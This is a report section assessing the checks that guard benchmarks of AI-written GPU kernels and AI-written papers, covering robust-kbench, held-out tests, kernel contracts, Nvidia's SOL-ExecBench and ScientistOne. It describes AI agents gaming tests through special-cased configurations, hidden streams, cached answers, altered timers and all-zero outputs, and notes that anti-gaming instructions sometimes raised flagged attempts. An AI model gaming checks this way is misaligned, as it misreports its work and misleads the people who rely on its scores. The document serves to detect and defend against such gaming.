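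## How well the repaired checks work

Ceder's group repaired its software by having it pass ambiguous measurements to a person. Developers of kernel-writing and paper-writing systems have mostly built stricter automatic checks instead. These catch many of the faults that got past the earlier checks, but the developers have seldom measured how many false results still get through.

### Sakana's second harness

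Sakana released robust-kbench, its replacement for KernelBench, in the same paper in which it lowered its average speedup from 3.13 to 1.49. KernelBench tests each task at a single size, while robust-kbench runs a kernel with several input sizes and several sets of starting values, so a kernel that works in only one setting is more likely to fail. It also measures running time in more than one way, records what the GPU did, and scans the source code for suspicious patterns. Some tasks include the backward pass, the extra computation that training requires. The best speedups on these tasks were about 2.5.

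Lange and colleagues also use language models to check kernels by reading their code. Compiling a kernel for a hardware test takes at least a minute, so the models first screen the kernels. One model checks for code that won't compile, one for faulty memory access and one for wrong numbers. In each round, the system writes eight kernels and tests the four with the most votes on hardware. The three models had accuracies of 82%, 80% and 73%. With this screening, the share of valid kernels rose from 55–70% to 80–85% for forward passes.

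The verifiers are a useful way to save GPU time, but the team tuned each one on only 30 kernels. An accuracy of 73% on 30 kernels is compatible with a true accuracy from about 54% to 88%. The team reports that the verifiers also did well on about 20 new kernels, but that is too few to narrow the range much. The three categories they were tested on are ordinary programming errors, so the accuracies don't show how often a verifier would recognise a kernel that exploits the harness.

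Even a known accuracy can be misleading when the claim is a record. Suppose a search produces 40 candidates for a task, and four of them are false but appear extremely fast. A final check makes the wrong decision 27% of the time, on correct and false candidates alike. On average, it accepts about 26 of the 36 correct candidates and one of the four false ones, so 96% of the accepted candidates are correct. But the record goes to the fastest accepted candidate. If the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one false candidate gets through and takes the record is

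1 − 0.73⁴ ≈ 72%.

If a check wrongly accepts 5% of false candidates and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of four is still 19%. If the four are near copies of one another, the check will tend to accept or reject them together, so at a 27% error rate the chance falls toward 27%. In Sakana's system, a false kernel also has to pass the hardware test, so the risk also depends on how often that test misses a false kernel.

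The new harness tested correctness in several settings, but the search optimised speed in only one. When the team timed finished kernels at new input sizes, two simple operations lost performance, while a larger block from an image-recognition network kept its gains.

### Kernels tuned to the tested settings

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) measured how often a speedup disappears outside the tested settings. Three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) wrote kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks on an Apple M1 Pro chip. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, a model revised the best kernel so far, and the harness kept the new version only if it scored higher on a few known configurations, which fix conditions such as the problem size, a parameter or the type of data. After the last round, the harness tested the final kernel on a held-out configuration.

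The searches produced 53 wins, meaning kernels at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting kernel on the known configurations. Sixteen of them (30%) gave wrong answers or fell short of that speedup on the held-out configuration. The causes varied:

- **Gaming (11 kernels).** Nine had code tuned to the tested configurations and slow code for the rest. Two gave wrong answers in a part of the code that the search had never run.
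- **Overfitting (3 kernels).** The kernel didn't single out particular configurations, but its method suited the sizes or data used in the search.
- **Harmless (2 kernels).** The improvement was real, but the starting kernel was already close to the hardware's limit on the held-out configuration.

In one gaming case, a parameter called d was 2 in every known configuration. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a special code path for that value, which it called "the benchmark case" in its notes, and reached a speedup of 8.14. On the held-out configuration, where d was 3, the kernel ran at 0.90 times the starting speed. The task description prohibited hardcoding such values, but the kernel did not break this rule because it read d at run time and then selected a path.

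"Gaming" is a harsh word for some of this. Programmers often write a special version for a common case, and an eightfold gain there may be worth a 10% loss elsewhere. The kernels failed because the task required code that worked well in general. Nobody had told the models to cheat. The boundaries between the causes are also uncertain. A language model assigned the causes, and a second model, without access to the first one's answers, agreed in 15 of the 21 cases it graded. The total of 16 was measured and doesn't depend on those judgements.

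A held-out test of correctness alone would have caught only two of the 16, because the other 14 gave right answers. The test must also measure speed, and its configuration must be hard to guess. Three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and some winners passed using a special path for it. Gallego reran those tasks with and without the information. Without it, all four special paths that depended on it disappeared, and one GPT-5.5 kernel's held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68.

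The same paper calculates how far a search's own score can be trusted. Suppose the developers draw N test configurations at random, the possible scores span a range B, and the search receives k bits of feedback. With a probability of at least 1 − β, the measured score exceeds the true average by no more than

r = B √(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N).

If the harness returns only whether each new kernel beat the old one, ten rounds give ten bits. With three configurations and β = 0.05, r is 1.33B, which is wider than the range of scores and so guarantees nothing. Reducing r to 0.1B would take about 530 configurations, or about 67,000 with the detailed timings the harness actually returned. These are worst-case figures, and the usual error may be much smaller. But they show why one test kept out of the search can be more informative than several used in every round.

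The 30% figure is a rough estimate because the study used one chip and ran most pairings of model and task only once. When Gallego repeated the search with the parameter d, the kernel again ran at about 0.89 times the starting speed on the held-out configuration, but this time it had no special path for d = 2. Another of the original wins didn't recur.

A kernel that works at other sizes may still speed up a complete program very little. *FastKernels* (2026) reports speedups of up to 6.6x for kernels, but at most 1.25x for the complete systems that run AI models. Much of that drop is expected. If a kernel accounts for a fifth of a program's running time, making it 6.6 times as fast makes the program only 1/(0.8 + 0.2/6.6) = 1.20 times as fast. More seriously, only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly in those systems without changes.

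### Writing down what a kernel must do

Many of these disputes arise because nobody has written down which inputs a kernel should handle. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) proposes that developers do so. It gives the example of the claim that a kernel "supports FP8", a format that stores each number in eight bits. The claim doesn't specify how precisely the kernel stores intermediate sums or which sizes it accepts, so two kernels can both meet it and give different answers.

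A contract under this proposal has eight parts:

1. an identifier
2. the operations it covers
3. the permitted inputs
4. the required output
5. the permitted error
6. the reference that defines the right answer
7. the test procedure
8. the pattern of errors that identifies a violation

A contract might help with Sakana's row-scaling kernel, which could overwrite correct values at some table sizes. The contract would have to require the number of columns to be a multiple of 128 and the number of rows to be a multiple of 8. A tester could then try 127, 128 and 129 columns to check whether the kernel rejects the sizes it can't handle. The kernel could still be useful, but its developers couldn't present it as a general replacement.

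Veit also requires developers to check the test procedure itself by supplying a correct kernel, an obviously broken one, and one that passes basic tests but violates the contract. If the procedure can't distinguish the third kernel from the correct one, either the procedure or the contract needs revision. This would have been an easy precaution for the AI CUDA Engineer, since one trial with a kernel that wrote nothing might have exposed the memory fault. The check works only if somebody thinks of a suitable bad kernel, though.

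Setting the permitted error is harder than the proposal suggests. Veit says developers should calculate it from the number format and the operation, because copying the measured error of an existing kernel would be circular. In his FP8 example, the format's rounding error is 6.25% and the permitted error is 0.5%, but the explanation doesn't show how to get from the first figure to the second. The existing kernel's reported error is 0.23%, so the permitted error looks like a measured value with some room added.

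The paper applies contracts to the AI CUDA Engineer and two other past incidents. That is evidence that the contract language can describe known failures, but not that developers would have written the right contract beforehand.

### Nvidia's defences against known exploits

Other developers have concentrated on blocking exploits they have already seen. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, describe an Nvidia benchmark of 235 tasks from 124 AI models, most of them tested at 16 sizes. When the team ran kernel-writing agents on these tasks, it found three families of exploits:

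- **Concurrency.** The program does its work where the timer doesn't record it, such as in a second stream.
- **Stored state.** The program computes the answer during the correctness test, saves it and returns the saved copy during the timing runs.
- **Changes to the environment.** The program replaces the function that measures time, or calculates with less precise numbers than the task requires.

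The harness runs each submission in a separate process. It waits for hidden GPU work to finish, moves the inputs to new memory addresses between runs and checks that nobody has altered the timing functions. It also rejects all-zero output when the right answer is something else. A language model reads the code for exploits that are hard to detect by running it, and a person reviews any program that might become a new baseline.

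These defences flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. Low precision accounted for 259, altered timing functions for 134, hidden streams for 100 and stored answers for 67. The harness therefore catches at least some examples of the timing exploit that inflated CUDA-L1's average. Lin and colleagues don't report how many exploits it misses.

If the check catches 90% of spurious submissions, the 589 it flagged imply that it missed about 65, less than 2% of the roughly 3,500 accepted. But Nvidia keeps only the fastest accepted program for each task as its new baseline. If each of the 65 was the fastest for a different task and the human reviewers didn't catch them, they would make up more than a quarter of the baselines, and legitimate kernels would look slow by comparison.

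Nvidia also bans extra streams altogether, despite their legitimate uses, because it expects large language-model kernels to gain little from them.

The benchmark scores a kernel by how close it comes to the shortest time the hardware allows. If the kernel takes T, the baseline takes T_b and the limit is T_min, the score is

S = (T_b − T_min) / ((T − T_min) + (T_b − T_min)).

If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, one that takes 75 microseconds scores 0.67, and one that takes 50 scores 1. A time below the limit prompts a review of both the kernel and the limit.

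This prevents the enormous scores that a faulty timer can produce, but a slow baseline can still make a kernel look good. With a baseline of 1,000 microseconds, the kernel that takes 100 would score 0.95. Nvidia uses optimised baselines to avoid this, but it hasn't released them, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores.

The hardware limit catches few exploits by itself. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports that its detector based on this limit rarely raised an alarm. Its full set of checks removed between 7 and 314 attempts from each version of the system for gaming the test or using only PyTorch. Without that filtering, the average speedup of one version running on GPT-5.2 would have been 5.34 instead of 2.85. Telling the models not to game the test did not reliably work. In one version, flagged attempts rose from 50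 to 95 after the developers added such instructions.

### How ScientistOne traces its claims

Google's ScientistOne applies stricter checks to papers. It follows citations from a few starting papers through a database, reads up to 100 papers in full and records where its information came from. It then searches for a program that scores well, discards programs flagged for breaking the task's rules, and runs ablations on the best one left. Meng and colleagues describe how it writes and checks the paper:

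1. A language model drafts an outline in which every factual claim has an evidence tag. The tag points to a line in a log, a saved score, an ablation result or a reference.
2. Ordinary code checks the tags. The reported score must match the best run's saved score, and everything a tag points to must exist. Each baseline must come from the literature notes or carry the label "estimated".
3. A language model acting as a critic looks for contradictions, exaggerated claims, missing comparisons and unfair baselines.
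4. The system rewrites the outline and removes claims it can't support. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the problems are gone or the outline stops improving.
5. A language model writes the paper one section at a time from the corrected outline.
6. A claim verifier checks the finished text, because rephrasing can introduce new errors. It compares numbers with the logs, statements about other papers with their abstracts, and method descriptions with the experimental records. The system then corrects or deletes the claims that fail.

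Step 2 uses ordinary code, so persuasive wording can't influence the result. The critic can consider questions that the code can't, but it is a language model and can overlook things.

Google's audit reproduced all 12 of ScientistOne's scores, found that 14 of 15 methods matched the code, and found no invented references among 337. However, ScientistOne's own developers designed the test. The reference check may also have been incomplete, because an appendix gives an average of 55 bibliography entries per ScientistOne paper, which would be about 830 in total rather than 337.

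A separate check compared 639 numerical claims in the 15 papers with the log. It matched 627 of them, and the team found that at most four of the other 12 were real mismatches. But the check accepts differences of up to 5%, so a result logged as 80% passes if the paper reports it as 83%, although those three percentage points could be the paper's whole advance. The stricter comparison in step 2 should catch such differences in the main score, but not in all the other numbers.

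Claims without numbers are harder to check. Google's automated reviewer accepted six of the 15 papers, more than it accepted from any other system in the audit. But it gave three papers on the same problem scores of 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. Meng and colleagues attribute such differences partly to exaggerated phrases like "near-optimal", which the claim verifier doesn't fully catch.

### Accurate reports of bad experiments

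A paper can pass every tracing check even if its experiment was poor. If a system reports only the luckiest of 20 equally accurate classifiers, as in the earlier example, the evidence tag leads to a real log entry of 80.9%, the method matches the code, and the gain of 0.9 points is calculated correctly, but none of these checks reveals the other 19 classifiers.

Rerunning a program can confirm its score even when the score no longer measures what the problem's designers wanted. This happened with the ScientistOne program that moved values between columns in the table-arranging problem. The evaluator counted the rows and characters but didn't check that each value stayed in its column. The auditors reran the program and got the same score, so it counts among the 12 successes.

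ScientistOne's critic checks some aspects of the design, such as whether the baselines are fair, but it can't find hidden overlap between training and test data by reading an outline. Developers could extend the tags to cover more of the experiment, for instance by requiring each paper to state how many variants the system tried and how the winner scored on fresh data. Both numbers can come from a log, but a reader would still have to judge whether the test suited the question. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't establish scientific correctness, and that fields without a fixed evaluator, such as biology, would need checks the team hasn't built.

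### Evidence from outside the development teams

The papers on robust-kbench, SOL-ExecBench and ScientistOne report only the developers' own tests. In an informative replication, another team would plant faults that the developers hadn't seen and count how many the checks missed. The team would also include kernels and papers without faults, because a check that rejects everything would catch every fault.

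Some outside evidence from KernelBench shows that a known fault can survive for a long time. In February 2025, METR had removed tasks with answers close to zero. In September 2026, *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* reported that all-zero output still passed on some tasks. KernelBench allowed an error of 0.0001 in 32-bit numbers and 0.01 in the less precise BF16 format, but the largest correct output in the softmax task was about 0.000004. The paper found the fault in four of 60 tasks in BF16 and in two of them in 32-bit numbers. Two kernels in its own results had exploited the fault, one with a recorded speedup of 1.74.

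An earlier repair may have made this fault worse. A row whose largest softmax output is 0.000004 must contain roughly 250,000 numbers or more, compared with 16,384 in the original task. The Stanford lab may have lengthened the rows when it enlarged short tasks. Nvidia's harness would probably catch the two kernels because it rejects all-zero output, but that doesn't help people who use KernelBench.

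*Correct First, Fast Second* (2026), a KernelBench study of a small language model on 30 tasks, reports that its researchers didn't audit their results for loopholes. They considered inflated results unlikely because the kernels were slower than the baseline on average and the best speedup was only 1.23. That is a good argument against large exploits of the kind Sakana found, but a weaker one against small exploits, since a kernel could reach 1.23 by doing a fraction of its work outside the timed stream. The researchers could have checked the kernel with the best speedup by hand.
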